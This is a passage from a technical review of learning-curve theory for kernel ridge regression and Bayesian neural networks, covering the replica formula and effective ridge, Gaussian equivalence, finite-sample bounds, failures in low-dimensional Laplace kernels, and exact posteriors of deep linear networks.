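Setting κ = s² + ε turns this into the effective-ridge equation with λ = s². The replica formula gives the same result. When c_ρ² = η_ρ on average and s² = λ, its numerator simplifies to (κ − λ)(1 − γ), and the excess error is κ − λ. For a learner whose assumptions are correct, the effective ridge is therefore its test error. Malzahn and Opper obtained the same equation by a variational method from statistical physics, provided that the average error is the same at every input.

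Sollich and Halees distinguish two regimes. While the error is far above the noise level, each example reduces the uncertainty around its own input and the noise hardly matters. With power-law eigenvalues, the error falls as P^(−(b−1)) in this regime. Once the error is far below the noise level, further examples mainly average out noise, and the decay slows to (P/s²)^(−(b−1)/b). For b = 2 the exponents are 1 and ½, so four times the data first cuts the error to a quarter and later only to a half. The exponential kernel exp(−|x − x′|/l) in one dimension has b = 2, and Sollich and Halees report that an exact calculation by Opper confirms the first exponent. Sollich extended the approximation in *Gaussian Process Regression with Mismatched Models* to targets drawn from a different process than the learner assumes. Bordelon and colleagues adapted the method to a single fixed target.

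Cohen, Malka and Ringel (2020), in *Learning curves for deep neural networks*, also use replicas but avoid the Gaussian step. They let the number of examples fluctuate, with a Poisson distribution of mean P, which changes the result little when P is large. The average over datasets then produces the exponent

P ∫ p(x) [exp(−Σ_i (fⁱ(x) − f̄(x))²/2λ) − 1] dx,

and they expand the inner exponential in powers of the squared error. At first order the theory is Gaussian, and the average predictor has learned fractions Pη_ρ/(λ + Pη_ρ), an older approximation known as the equivalent kernel. It has the same form as the replica result, with the bare ridge λ in place of κ. The second order supplies a correction.

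For uniform data on a sphere, Canatar and colleagues recover both orders by expanding their own formula in κ − λ. The expansion is useful only when this difference is small. In the equal-eigenvalue model at a = 0.5 with λ = 1, the first-order expansion gives a learned fraction of 0.33, the second-order expansion gives 0.19, and the full formula gives 0.22. With λ = 0.1, they give 0.83, 0.60 and 0.43 respectively. At λ = 0, the first-order expansion predicts perfect learning from a single example.

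The NTK limit of gradient descent corresponds to λ = 0, so Cohen and colleagues needed a way around this failure. They expand the kernel in powers of x·x′. For two random inputs on a high-dimensional unit sphere, (x·x′)^k is tiny when k is large, but it is 1 for an input paired with itself. High powers therefore appear almost exclusively on the diagonal of the kernel matrix, where they act as a ridge. Cohen and colleagues cut the series after a chosen degree and add the discarded coefficients to λ, which gives the calculation a nonzero ridge even when λ = 0. They describe this using the renormalisation group, a method for removing fine-scale degrees of freedom from a physical theory while keeping their effect on the rest. The result matches the effective ridge, in which the unlearned modes also act only as regularisation.

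For a general input distribution, the second-order term of the field theory contains averages of products of four eigenfunctions, which describe how learning one mode interferes with another. On the uniform sphere, symmetry removes this interference. For other input distributions, these averages can differ from their values for Gaussian features, and the replica formula does not include the difference.

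## When kernel features can be treated as Gaussian

The replica formula assumes that the residuals are Gaussian, but the eigenfunctions that make them up are not independent. On a circle, for example, cos θ = 1 implies θ = 0, which fixes the value of every other sine and cosine. The formula still fits many measured learning curves closely because the eigenfunctions need to resemble Gaussian variables in only one respect.

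### The predictive variance must be nearly constant

The derivation that Bordelon and colleagues adapted from Gaussian processes, which adds one example at a time, shows what the features have to satisfy. Let ψ(x) be the vector of all eigenfunction values φ_ρ(x), let Λ be the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, and define

G = [Λ⁻¹ + (1/λ) Σ_μ ψ(x_μ)ψ(x_μ)ᵀ]⁻¹.

Without label noise, the excess error for a given training set is cᵀΛ⁻¹G²Λ⁻¹c, where c is the vector of target coefficients. The training inputs therefore affect the error only through G. One more example x changes G to

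G − Gψψᵀ G / (λ + ψᵀGψ),  with ψ = ψ(x).

Averaging the numerator and the denominator separately replaces ψᵀGψ with its mean, which equals the trace of G for any distribution of orthonormal features. If ψᵀGψ varies little across inputs and training sets, averaging separately is accurate, and the shapes of the eigenfunctions do not matter.

The quadratic form ψᵀGψ is V(x), the predictive variance at x of a Gaussian process with kernel K and noise variance λ. The effective ridge κ is λ plus the average of V(x), so the formula is reliable when λ + V(x) is about the same at every new input.

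With 1,000 independent Gaussian features and G equal to the identity matrix divided by 1,000, V has mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/1000), or 4.5%. Replacing the Gaussian features with random signs makes V exactly 1, so V can vary even less when features are far from Gaussian. If instead all 1,000 Gaussian features of an input are multiplied by one common factor, equally likely to be √0.5 or √1.5, they remain uncorrelated and keep their unit variance, but V is close to either 0.5 or 1.5. The formula fails when many features are large at the same inputs.

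### Theorems with finite-sample error bounds

In random-matrix theory, a deterministic equivalent is a non-random expression that approximates a random one. Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024) prove in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* that the replica formula is a deterministic equivalent of the test error. Their theorem bounds the relative error of this approximation at finite P. It holds with high probability for a single training set, which makes it stronger than a statement about the average over training sets.

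Cheng and Montanari had already proved bounds of this kind, assuming a very smooth target and features whose quadratic forms all concentrate as tightly as those of independent, light-tailed variables. Most nonlinear kernels on a sphere violate the condition on the features because their high-degree eigenfunctions have heavy tails. Misiakiewicz and Saeed handle such kernels by splitting the spectrum at some mode m and imposing a different condition on each part.

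For the first m features, every fixed quadratic form must stay close to its mean. A factor C₁(m) measures how much larger the deviations are than for Gaussian features. The remaining features must contribute almost a multiple of the identity to the kernel matrix, so that they act purely as a ridge. This requires the ratio

r(m) = (λ + Σ_(ρ>m) η_ρ) / η_(m+1)

to be much larger than P. Without a ridge, r(m) is roughly the number of modes that share the tail of the spectrum. With the largest eigenvalue scaled to 1, and apart from logarithmic factors and a mild dependence on the spectrum, the relative error of the formula is at most of order

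[C₁(m)/√P + C₂ √(P/r(m))] / (λ + Σ_(ρ>m) η_ρ)⁶,

where C₂ measures how far the tail's contribution departs from a multiple of the identity. The theorem also limits how fast the moments of the target may grow, but it does not require the target to have a finite kernel norm.

For inputs uniform on a sphere and a kernel that depends on the dot product, the bound becomes

√(N₀^(ℓ−1)/P) + √(P/N₀^(ℓ+1)),

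where ℓ is the integer closest to ln P/ln N₀. With N₀ = 100 this is 0.20 at P = 100 and 0.35 at P = 1,000, before the unspecified constants. The guarantee is tightest when P is near a power of N₀ and weakest halfway between two powers, where it is of order N₀^(−1/4).

The formula matches simulations far better than one would expect from these numbers. Misiakiewicz and Saeed simulated ridgeless regression for three kernels, with N₀ = 24, label noise of variance 0.1, up to 20,000 examples and 50 training sets per point. The formula followed the measured curves even at small P and through several peaks, although N₀^(−1/4) is 0.45 here.

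The sixth power in the denominator excludes an important class of problems. With eigenvalues η_ρ = ρ^(−2) and no ridge, r(m) is about m, so m has to exceed P, and the remaining eigenvalues sum to less than 1/P. The denominator then inflates the bound by a factor of more than P⁶, which makes the theorem uninformative. A Laplace kernel on a line has this problem, but a smooth kernel in high dimension can avoid it by having a fixed share of its eigenvalue sum in unlearned modes.

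### Random features and the linear-plus-noise model

Theorists first worked out Gaussian equivalence for neural networks in the random-feature model, a network with one hidden layer whose hidden weights are fixed at random values, so that training fits only the readout. Training amounts to ridge regression on the N features φ(h_i(x)), and the corresponding kernel is the empirical kernel C of the finite network.

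Let the inputs lie on a sphere of squared length N₀ and let σ² = 1, so that each h_i is close to a standard Gaussian variable over random inputs. Gaussian equivalence makes the replacement

φ(h_i) → μ₀ + μ₁h_i + μ₂ξ_i,

where ξ_i is standard Gaussian noise, drawn afresh for every unit and every input. With u a standard Gaussian variable, the constants are

μ₀ = E[φ(u)],  μ₁ = E[uφ(u)],  μ₂² = E[φ(u)²] − μ₀² − μ₁².

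These values give both sides the same mean, variance and correlation with h_i. For ReLU, μ₀ = 0.399, μ₁ = 0.5 and μ₂ = 0.301.

The part of φ that the noise replaces is a fixed function of the input, made up of quadratic and higher-degree terms. A rough estimate shows why it behaves like noise. The weight vectors of two units have a normalised overlap of order 1/√N₀, so the correlation between their degree-k terms is of order N₀^(−k/2). An N × N matrix with random entries of size ε has eigenvalues of order ε√N. If N grows in proportion to N₀, the correlations between linear terms therefore produce eigenvalues of order 1, and those between quadratic terms produce eigenvalues of order 1/√N₀. For N = N₀ = 400, these orders are 1 and 0.05. The higher-degree parts of different units are then effectively uncorrelated, as independent noise would be.

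The Gaussian replacement therefore applies in the proportional limit when the weights are independent of the target and the inputs have no dominant direction. It fails once both N and P are of order N₀², because the quadratic terms become learnable. Training the hidden weights can also make it fail by aligning them with the target.

Where the equivalence holds, it severely limits what the network can learn. Fisher, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* that earlier analyses found random-feature models in this limit can approximate only what linear functions of the input can. For example, a target consisting of a single ReLU unit has variance 0.341, of which the linear part accounts for 0.25, or 73%. The other 27% acts as label noise as long as P stays proportional to N₀. Cui (2024), in *Topics in statistical physics of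 high-dimensional machine learning*, also identifies cases where Gaussian universality limits what a network can express.

Other authors have proved the equivalence for ordinary training on function values. Fisher and colleagues extend it to training on both values and gradients of the target. Their extension relies partly on numerical evidence, uses the replica method and assumes that the order parameters concentrate. They compared the resulting curves with 1,000 simulations for ReLU features, with N₀ = 100, P/N₀ = 2.345 and a ridge of 0.001. The theory reproduced the simulated errors for both kinds of training, including a double-descent peak as the number of features varied.

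Cui also describes a more general Gaussian model in which the target and the learner use different feature maps. The model keeps only the covariances of the features, and Cui and co-authors proved a formula for its asymptotic training and test errors. The formula matches learning curves on several real datasets, with features from random projections or from trained networks. On these tasks, the covariances were enough to predict the error even though the features were not Gaussian.

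### Tests on kernels and wide networks

Bordelon and colleagues tested the kernel formula under favourable conditions, with inputs uniform on a sphere, where the eigenfunctions are known exactly. They used the NTK of a four-layer ReLU network and a target made of 300 kernel functions centred on random points. Over 50 trials, the error in each degree of spherical harmonic followed its predicted curve. This held for N₀ = 10 with ridges of 0 and 5, and for N₀ = 100.

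They then trained three finite networks by stochastic gradient descent, and the ridgeless NTK formula fitted the results, averaged over 25 trials, for all three. The first had 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU units, and learned targets made of harmonics of a single degree. The second had four layers, with 500 units in each hidden layer. Its error on a quadratic target began to fall only beyond about 200 examples, as predicted, and it learned nothing of a degree-4 target in the range tested. The third, with 8,000 hidden units, learned the output of another random network with 25 inputs.

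The result at width 500 is notable because 200 examples give a load of α = 0.4, which is not obviously close to the infinite-width limit. However, the plots show the logarithm of the error, which makes a 10% discrepancy hard to see, and these targets are much simpler than image labels.

Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on real images. They used the NTK of a two-layer network to predict the errors for telling 0s from 1s and 8s from 9s in MNIST, and measured the errors over 50 trials. The formula matched both measured curves, including the slower learning of 8s and 9s. The eigenvalues were nearly the same for the two tasks, but the target's cumulative power rose more slowly for 8s and 9s. With a Gaussian kernel and added label noise of variance 0.5, the formula also reproduced a peak in the error on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The measured bias and variance confirmed that the variance alone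 caused the peak.

No theorem covers these image tests. Misiakiewicz and Saeed say their conditions are hard to verify, and they too rely on a numerical comparison for MNIST. The comparison shows close agreement for a five-layer NTK and two Gaussian kernels at zero ridge.

### From the data covariance to the learning curve

In these image experiments, the researchers obtained the eigenvalues by diagonalising a large kernel matrix. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, replace that step with an explicit approximation. It applies to kernels that depend only on the lengths of the two inputs and their dot product. On a sphere with the typical length of the data, such a kernel has an expansion

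K(x, x′) = Σ_k (a_k/k!) (x·x′)^k.

Let ν_i be the eigenvalues of the data covariance matrix and z_i the corresponding principal components, scaled to unit variance. Karkada and colleagues take the eigenfunctions to be products of Hermite polynomials, the orthogonal polynomials of the Gaussian distribution, which begin 1, z and (z² − 1)/√2. A product with degree k_i in component i and total degree k then has the eigenvalue

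η = a_k Π_i ν_i^(k_i).

For a Gaussian kernel of width w, a_k is proportional to w^(−2k). Suppose ν₁/w² = 0.1 and ν₂/w² = 0.005. The quadratic polynomial in z₁ has relative eigenvalue 0.1² = 0.01 and the linear function z₂ has 0.005, so kernel regression learns the quadratic function first. The unequal variances of real data can thus change the order of learning from that on a uniform sphere, where every linear function has the same eigenvalue.

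Karkada and colleagues prove that this eigensystem is correct for Gaussian data in the limits of a very wide Gaussian kernel and of a dot-product kernel whose coefficients a_k fall very quickly. Outside these limits, it is an ansatz. It also requires a stronger assumption than the replica formula, because it models the inputs themselves as Gaussian, while the replica formula requires only that the predictive variance concentrate.

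They tested the approach on CIFAR-5m (about five million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10), SVHN house numbers, and ImageNet reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. Each experiment used a ridge of 0.001 and up to 50 trials with 5,000 test images each. The predictions matched the measured curves for polynomial targets and for real labels such as vehicles versus animals, and also gave the number of examples needed to reduce the squared error to 0.5, including the constant factor. For the Laplace kernel and the ReLU NTK, these results depended on preprocessing that partly equalised the variances of the principal components and scaled every image to the same length.

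The eigensystem becomes inaccurate in three situations. The first is when the kernel is too narrow for successive terms of the expansion to shrink quickly. The second, for the Laplace kernel and the ReLU NTK, is when the data have an effective dimension (Σν_i)²/Σν_i² below about 20, because input lengths then vary too much. The third is when the data are too far from Gaussian. The fit worsened from CIFAR-10 to SVHN to MNIST, and was worst on a table of mushroom attributes. It was better for more complicated images because their leading principal components looked more Gaussian.

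### Errors in the eigenvalues and coefficients

A failed prediction may come from the replica formula or from wrong values entered into it. Karkada and colleagues separated the two by holding one set of measured curves fixed and computing the predictions in four ways:

| Source of the eigenvalues and coefficients | Result |
|---|---|
| Hermite eigensystem, polynomials made orthogonal on the data | Good agreement |
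| Diagonalising a 25,000 × 25,000 kernel matrix | Worsens as P approaches 25,000 |
| Hermite eigensystem, coefficients fitted one after another | Good at first, then worsens |
| Gaussian data with equal variance in all directions | Clearly wrong |

The replica formula is the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from its inputs.

The problem in the second row comes from the equation for κ. At zero ridge, the learned fractions of all modes must sum to P. A matrix built from 25,000 images has only 25,000 modes, so as P approaches that number, every fraction must approach 1 and κ must fall to zero. The true kernel has more modes, which would keep κ positive. Karkada and colleagues' own method stops at 30,000 polynomials, and they avoid a similar error by adding the sum of the missing eigenvalues to the ridge.

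The error in the third row comes from the target coefficients. The Hermite polynomials overlap slightly on real images, so fitting them one after another counts some of the target's power twice. Making the polynomials orthogonal on a sample of 80,000 images removes the overlap. The errors tend to average out when the target's power is spread over many modes, but with real labels the power is often concentrated in a few.

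Canatar and colleagues solved the eigenvalue problem on the dataset itself. The resulting eigenvalues and coefficients are exact when images are drawn at random from that dataset, so the calculation is a cleaner test of the formula, though it is less informative about images outside the dataset.

Generalised cross-validation avoids eigenvalues and target coefficients altogether. According to the replica theory, the training error is (λ/κ)² times the test error on noisy labels, and κ is approximately P divided by the trace of (K + λI)⁻¹. Combining the two gives

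test error ≈ P yᵀ(K + λI)⁻²y / [Tr (K + λI)⁻¹]².

The explicit factors of λ cancel, so the estimate also works at zero ridge. Misiakiewicz and Saeed prove that it is accurate under essentially the same conditions as the formula, for a range of ridges that includes zero. The estimate needs only the kernel matrix and the training labels, so if it is inaccurate, that suggests the concentration assumption fails.

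### Laplace kernels in low dimension

The Laplace kernel exp(−|x − x′|/l) on a line provides such a failure. Let P inputs be uniform on an interval of length 1, and let the ridge be zero. Between two neighbouring training points a distance g apart, at a fraction t of the way across, the predictive variance is

V = (2/l) g t(1 − t)

for g much smaller than l. It vanishes at the training points and is largest halfway between them. The gaps have an approximately exponential distribution, and averaging over them and over t gives a mean of 2/(3lP) and a standard deviation 0.89 times as large. This ratio does not shrink as P grows, so V never becomes nearly constant.

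For a target drawn from the same Gaussian process, the mean of V is the true average error. The replica formula gives κ = 1/(2lP), which has the correct exponent but is a quarter too low at every large P.

The Gaussian approximation can also predict the wrong exponent for the learning curve. Tomasini, Sclocchi and Wyart (2022), in *Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression*, study the classification target sign(x) with a density of inputs that vanishes as |x|^χ at the boundary between the classes. The nearest of the P training points on either side of the boundary lie at distances of order P^(−1/(1+χ)) from it, and at zero ridge the predictor runs almost straight from −1 to +1 between them. A new input falls in this gap with probability of order 1/P, and its error is then of order 1. Tomasini and colleagues prove that the test error falls as 1/P for every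 χ ≥ 0.

With the kernel's actual eigenvalues and target coefficients, the replica formula instead predicts an exponent of 1 + χ/(χ + 2), which is 4/3 for χ = 1. Going from 100 to 10,000 examples then cuts the true error by a factor of 100, while the formula predicts a factor of 464.

The error depends on the positions of two training points, so it keeps varying between training sets however large P is. The eigenfunctions have the same problem because they all grow as |x|^(−χ/4) near the boundary, so they are large at the same inputs, like the features with a common factor. For χ = 1 and P = 10,000, the predictive variance is of order 1/100 in the gap at the boundary and of order 1/10,000 at typical inputs. The formula uses one average for both, but the target's error comes almost entirely from the gap.

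Tomasini and colleagues find that the formula works when the ridge λ is well above P^(−1/(1+χ)) and fails when it is well below. This crossover is of the same order as the predictive variance in the gap. Above it, λ dominates the sum λ + V(x), so the sum is nearly constant even though V(x) varies. Simulations averaged over 200 training sets confirmed the crossover.

Poor estimates of the spectrum cannot explain the result. Tomasini and colleagues obtained most of the eigenvalues from a differential equation for the eigenfunctions, and calculated the first 10,000 target coefficients by projecting the target onto its solutions. They also tested the cross-validation formula, under the name kernel alignment risk estimator, and it failed at the same ridge.

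In higher dimension the discrepancy shrinks. For data of intrinsic dimension d, non-rigorous scaling arguments give a true exponent of (1 + χ)/(d + χ) and a replica exponent of (1 + 1/d)(1 + χ)/(1 + d + χ). For χ = 1:

| Intrinsic dimension d | True exponent | Replica exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.333 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.343 |
| 10 | 0.182 | 0.183 |

Simulations at d = 2 supported the scaling. Tomasini and colleagues also divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups and fitted the model with d = 35 and χ = 1.5. At small ridge, the predictor's fluctuations near the class boundary only halved as P grew a hundredfold, so the predictor was still far from self-averaging there. Yet for these values of d and χ, the true and predicted exponents differ by only about 0.1%, which is too small to detect in a learning curve on images.

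## Exact formulas for linear networks of any finite width

At finite width, a network's outputs are Gaussian only when conditioned on its empirical kernel C, which is random. In a linear network, the distribution of C is simple enough to average over exactly for any N, L, P and N₀.

### Linear in the input but not in the weights

With φ(h) = h and one output, the network computes

f(x) = a·W_L ⋯ W₁x / √(N^L N₀) = θ·x,

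where θ is a vector with N₀ components. It can represent only the functions that ordinary linear regression can, but its output is a polynomial of degree L + 1 in the weights. With one input, one hidden unit and one hidden layer, f = awx, and the loss ½(y − awx)² has degree four in a and w. Its minima form the hyperbola aw = y/x, and it has a saddle point at a = w = 0. The posterior over the weights is therefore far from Gaussian.

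Depth changes only the prior over θ. The components of θ are independent Gaussian variables when the network has no hidden layers. Adding hidden layers makes them dependent, because they all contain the same later weights, but they remain uncorrelated.

### The Wishart argument

Let the vector h_i hold the values of hidden unit i in layer ℓ on the P training inputs. Given the layer below, the N vectors h_i are independent Gaussian vectors with covariance C_(ℓ−1), where C₀ = K₀. The matrix of overlaps in layer ℓ,

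C_ℓ = (σ²/N) Σ_i h_i h_iᵀ,

is therefore exactly a Wishart matrix. Now take any fixed vector s with P components. Each s·h_i is a Gaussian number with variance sᵀC_(ℓ−1)s, so

sᵀC_ℓ s = σ² (sᵀC_(ℓ−1)s) q_ℓ,

where q_ℓ is the sum of N squared standard Gaussian variables, divided by N. In other words, q_ℓ is a chi-squared variable with N degrees of freedom divided by N. Its mean is 1 and its variance is 2/N, and its distribution depends neither on s nor on the data. A nonlinear network breaks this step because s·φ(h_i) is not Gaussian and the shape of its distribution depends on s.

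The outputs f on the training inputs are Gaussian given C_L, so their characteristic function is the average of exp(−½ sᵀC_L s). Applying the contraction L times, from the top layer down, gives

E[exp(i s·f)] = E[exp(−½ Q sᵀKs)],  Q = q₁q₂ ⋯ q_L,

where K = σ^(2L)K₀ is the infinite-width NNGP kernel. This holds for every s with the same distribution of Q, so the outputs are distributed exactly like √Q times a Gaussian vector with covariance K. Bassetti, Gherardi and colleagues (2024), in *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks with multiple outputs*, prove this by the same layer-by-layer route, and also treat several outputs, for which matrices replace the numbers q_ℓ. If the layers have different widths, each q_ℓ has its own number of degrees of freedom.

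Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2021), in *Depth induces scale-averaging in overparameterized linear Bayesian neural networks*, derive the same mixture from the other end of the network, by fixing every weight except those of the first layer. The output f(x) is then the inner product of a fixed vector v with the Gaussian vector W₁x/√N₀, so it is Gaussian with covariance |v|²K₀. The later layers affect the output distribution only through the squared length |v|² = σ^(2L)Q.

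Averaging a Gaussian over the random matrices C_L produces the same distribution of outputs as averaging it over the random numbers Q. This does not mean that the empirical kernel C_L equals QK. When N < P ≤ N₀, C_L has zero eigenvalues and QK generally has none.

### How far the prior is from Gaussian

The kurtosis of a variable with mean zero is its fourth moment divided by the square of its variance. It is 3 for a Gaussian. For one output of the linear network it is 3E[Q²]/E[Q]², and since the q_ℓ are independent with E[q_ℓ²] = 1 + 2/N,

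kurtosis = 3(1 + 2/N)^L.

For N = 100 this is 3.06 with one hidden layer, 3.31 with five and 21.7 with a hundred. If L and N grow together, the kurtosis tends to 3 exp(2L/N), so the outputs never become Gaussian. In that limit ln Q is a sum of many small independent terms and becomes Gaussian itself, with mean −L/N and variance 2L/N. (An appendix in Hanin and Zlokapa's work on depth, discussed below, prints half of each value, which would not reproduce the kurtosis.)

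The tails of the output distribution are further from Gaussian than the kurtosis suggests. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan show in *Exact marginal prior distributions of finite Bayesian neural networks* that the probability of an output larger than ρ falls roughly as exp(−ρ^(2/(L+1))), up to constants. At any finite width, a network with one hidden layer therefore has exponential tails, and one with three has tails like exp(−√ρ). An expansion in powers of 1/N does not capture these tails because at every finite order it gives a Gaussian multiplied by a polynomial. A single narrow layer can also make the outputs clearly non-Gaussian. Since q_ℓ has variance 2/N_ℓ, a layer of two units between layers of 100 multiplies the kurtosis by 2.

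### Meijer G-functions

The moments of Q are easy to write down because the moments of independent factors multiply:

E[Q^t] = [(2/N)^t Γ(N/2 + t)/Γ(N/2)]^L.

Recovering the density from the moments requires an integral over complex t, called an inverse Mellin transform. Meijer G-functions are special functions defined by such integrals of gamma functions. For L = 1 the density of Q is the chi-squared density, for L = 2 it contains a Bessel function, and for larger L it is in general written as a Meijer G-function. *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property* (2021) traces this formula to a 1970 result by Springer and Thompson on products of independent normal variables.

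Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan used these functions to write the exact prior of a deep linear network's output on a single input. Their formula matched histograms of 10⁸ random networks at every width and depth they plotted, including networks with one unit per layer. For one hidden layer the density is a Bessel function, and with N = 2 it is the Laplace distribution, whose kurtosis of 6 agrees with the formula above. The characteristic function for one hidden layer, (1 + sᵀKs/N)^(−N/2), has the form of a multivariate Student's t density, but the prior's density does not. Bassetti and colleagues call this prior a multivariate Student's t-distribution, which would require the inverse of Q to be chi-squared.

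Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2021) independently derived the single-input prior in *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* by conditioning on one layer at a time. They also showed that its moments at infinite depth match those of a Gaussian variable multiplied by a log-normal one, as the Gaussian limit of ln Q implies.

Both groups extended the formula to ReLU networks. For one input, each hidden unit is active with probability ½, and the active units form a smaller linear network. The prior is therefore a weighted sum of linear-network priors, one for each possible number of active units in each layer, plus a point mass at zero for networks in which some layer has no active units. The kurtosis becomes 3(1 + 5/N)^L, or 3.83 for five layers of 100 units. This result covers only one input at a time, because two inputs generally activate different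 units. It therefore does not give the joint distribution of P outputs, which is required to compute a posterior. *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) uses the single-input prior, without the point mass, to estimate a single vector.

### The exact posterior

For squared loss, the posterior at any temperature is also a mixture of Gaussian processes. Given Q, the network's prior is a Gaussian process with kernel QK. The posterior mean m_Q(x₀) and variance s_Q²(x₀) follow from the Gaussian-process formulas given earlier, with every kernel value multiplied by Q.

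Training also changes the distribution of Q. Bayes' rule multiplies its prior density p(Q) by the probability of the labels given Q:

p(Q | y) ∝ p(Q) det(QK + TI)^(−1/2) exp(−½ yᵀ(QK + TI)⁻¹y).

The partition function is the integral of the right-hand side over Q, up to a known constant. Bassetti and colleagues write it as an integral over the L separate factors q_ℓ. A network with 784 inputs and five hidden layers of 200 units has 317,000 weights, and this formula reduces the integral over all of them to an integral over five numbers.

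The exact posterior is a mixture of Gaussian processes in which each network drawn has a single value of Q, shared by all inputs. Its mean prediction is the average of m_Q over Q, and its variance is the average of s_Q² plus the variance of m_Q over Q. Replacing Q by its most probable value gives a single Gaussian process with kernel QK. At finite width this is an approximation, which a self-consistent equation for Q makes precise when N and P are large. The mixture is exact for linear units without biases, independent Gaussian weights with equal variance within each layer, squared loss and one output.

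At zero temperature the formulas simplify, provided that K is invertible. This requires P ≤ N₀, since K has rank at most N₀. Rescaling a kernel then changes only the variance, so

m(x₀) = k₀ᵀK⁻¹y,  variance = ⟨Q⟩ s²(x₀),

where s² is the infinite-width variance and ⟨Q⟩ is the posterior average of Q. Neither width nor depth affects the mean prediction. The squared bias, and with it the learning curve of the average predictor, is that of ridgeless regression with a linear kernel. Finite width changes only the spread of the draws, by a factor that depends on the labels.

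One training example with N = 2 and L = 1 shows the size of this effect. If K(x₁, x₁) = 1, the posterior average is ⟨Q⟩ = |y₁|/√2 + ½. Take a test input at 60 degrees to the training input, for which the infinite-width variance is 0.75:

| Target y₁ | Mean prediction | ⟨Q⟩ | Variance, N = 2 | Variance, infinite width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.571 | 0.428 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.207 | 0.905 | 0.75 |
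| 3 | 1.5 | 2.621 | 1.966 | 0.75 |

A large label is evidence for a large Q, and hence for large outputs everywhere. At positive temperature, the mean also depends on Q. In this example, it is 0.5 y₁ times the average of Q/(Q + T), so a larger Q means less shrinkage.

The labels also alter the hidden layers. For σ = 1 and zero temperature, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan find that the posterior average of the first layer's overlap matrix is

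⟨C₁⟩ = K₀ + (1/N)(⟨1/Q⟩ yyᵀ − K₀).

Each entry of the overlap matrix changes by only about 1/N, but the matrix yyᵀ has an eigenvalue |y|² of order P. The overlaps therefore gain a component of order P/N along the label vector. In a linear network with one output, this change affects the predictions only through Q.

### Labels as a measurement of Q

The role of depth becomes clearer from a property of the prior. At zero temperature the labels enter the posterior of Q only through the number

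r = yᵀK⁻¹y / P,

the mean squared label after K has been used to standardise the labels. Under the prior, y is √Q times a Gaussian vector with covariance K, so r is exactly Q times an independent chi-squared variable with P degrees of freedom, divided by P. In effect, r is a measurement of Q with a relative error of about √(2/P).

Hanin and Zlokapa (2023), in *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks*, derived exact Meijer-G formulas for the evidence and the posterior in this setting. The evidence, which Bayesian statisticians use to compare models, is the probability density that a model assigns to the training labels. The parameters of the G-function are N/2 for each hidden layer and P/2 for the data, so the training set affects the evidence as an additional layer of P units would. This is because r is a product of L + 1 chi-squared factors.

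How far the labels move Q depends on the precision of the measurement relative to the prior. Before training, ln Q has a variance of about 2L/N, and the measurement error of ln r has a variance of about 2/P. The ratio of the two is

λ = LP/N,

which Hanin and Zlokapa call the effective depth of the posterior. (This λ is unrelated to the ridge.) They motivate it differently, by arguing heuristically that a product of L random N × N matrices has an effective rank of about N/L, which makes λ the number of examples per effective degree of freedom.

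The prior on Q is wider in deeper networks because a large change in Q can be spread over many layers. Baglioni and colleagues give a large-deviation formula for a product of L such factors, in which the probability density of an unusual value of Q falls as exp(−NL(Q^(1/L) − 1 − ln Q^(1/L))/2). For Q = 2 and N = 100, the exponent is −15.3 with one hidden layer and −2.5 with five.

### Limits of depth, width and data

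When L, P and N all grow with LP/N fixed, while L/N and P/N go to zero, the competition between prior and measurement has a simple form. The logarithm of the posterior density of ln Q is approximately

−N(ln Q)²/(4L) − (P/2)(ln Q + r/Q).

Both terms are of order P, so Q concentrates at the maximum, where

ln Q = λ(r/Q − 1).

This derivation is heuristic, but Hanin and Zlokapa prove an equivalent equation for σ = 1 by expanding the Meijer G-functions. For r close to 1, the solution is approximately Q = r^(λ/(1+λ)). At λ = 0, the posterior has the prior value Q = 1, and Q approaches the measured value r as λ grows. A network with 10 hidden layers of 1,000 units trained on 100 examples has λ = 1, as does one with 20 such layers trained on 50 examples.

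The result depends on how the three sizes grow. For σ = 1, and with r tending to a constant whenever P grows:

| Limit | Q under the prior | Q under the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| N grows, L and P fixed | 1 | 1 |
| N and P grow in proportion, L fixed | 1 | between 1 and r |
| L, P and N grow, LP/N fixed, L/N and P/N → 0 | 1 | solves ln Q = λ(r/Q − 1) |
| L, P and N grow in proportion | log-normal | r |

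In the last row, λ is infinite because LP/N grows in proportion to N. The prior on Q stays broad, so a large training set determines Q completely. Whenever P grows, Q concentrates on one value, and the mixture becomes a single Gaussian process whose kernel scale depends on the labels. Hanin and Zlokapa's limits also keep P/N₀ fixed below 1.

### The evidence-maximising prior

A shallow network can reach the same posterior if the prior variance is chosen after seeing the labels. Suppose Q is fixed at 1 and we multiply the kernel by a constant c. The log-evidence then depends on c as

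−(P/2)(ln c + r/c),

which is largest at c = r. Hanin and Zlokapa prove that maximising the evidence over σ² leads, as P grows, to this one Gaussian posterior for every depth and choice of layer widths. Let θ* be the shortest vector that fits the training data exactly, and define ν = N₀|θ*|²/P, which equals r when σ = 1. At fixed depth the best weight variance is

σ*² = ν^(1/(L+1)).

For ν = 4, the optimum is 2 with one hidden layer and 1.13 with ten. It moves towards 1 as depth grows, whatever the data.

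Very deep networks with a generic prior match shallow networks with a tuned one. When L, N and P grow in proportion with σ² = 1, the posterior has Q = ν. At fixed depth, the variance that maximises the evidence gives the kernel the same overall scale, so the predictions have the same distribution. The deep network needs no tuning because its prior already allows a wide range of scales.

In the limit with LP/N fixed, the evidence increases with λ. As λ goes from 0 to ∞, the logarithm of the evidence rises by (P/2)(ν − 1 − ln ν), which is 81 for P = 100 and ν = 4. If depth is proportional to width, changing the constant of proportionality alters the evidence only by a factor of order 1 and leaves the limiting posterior the same. Hanin and Zlokapa see these results as a principled reason to prefer deep networks when the prior cannot depend on the data.

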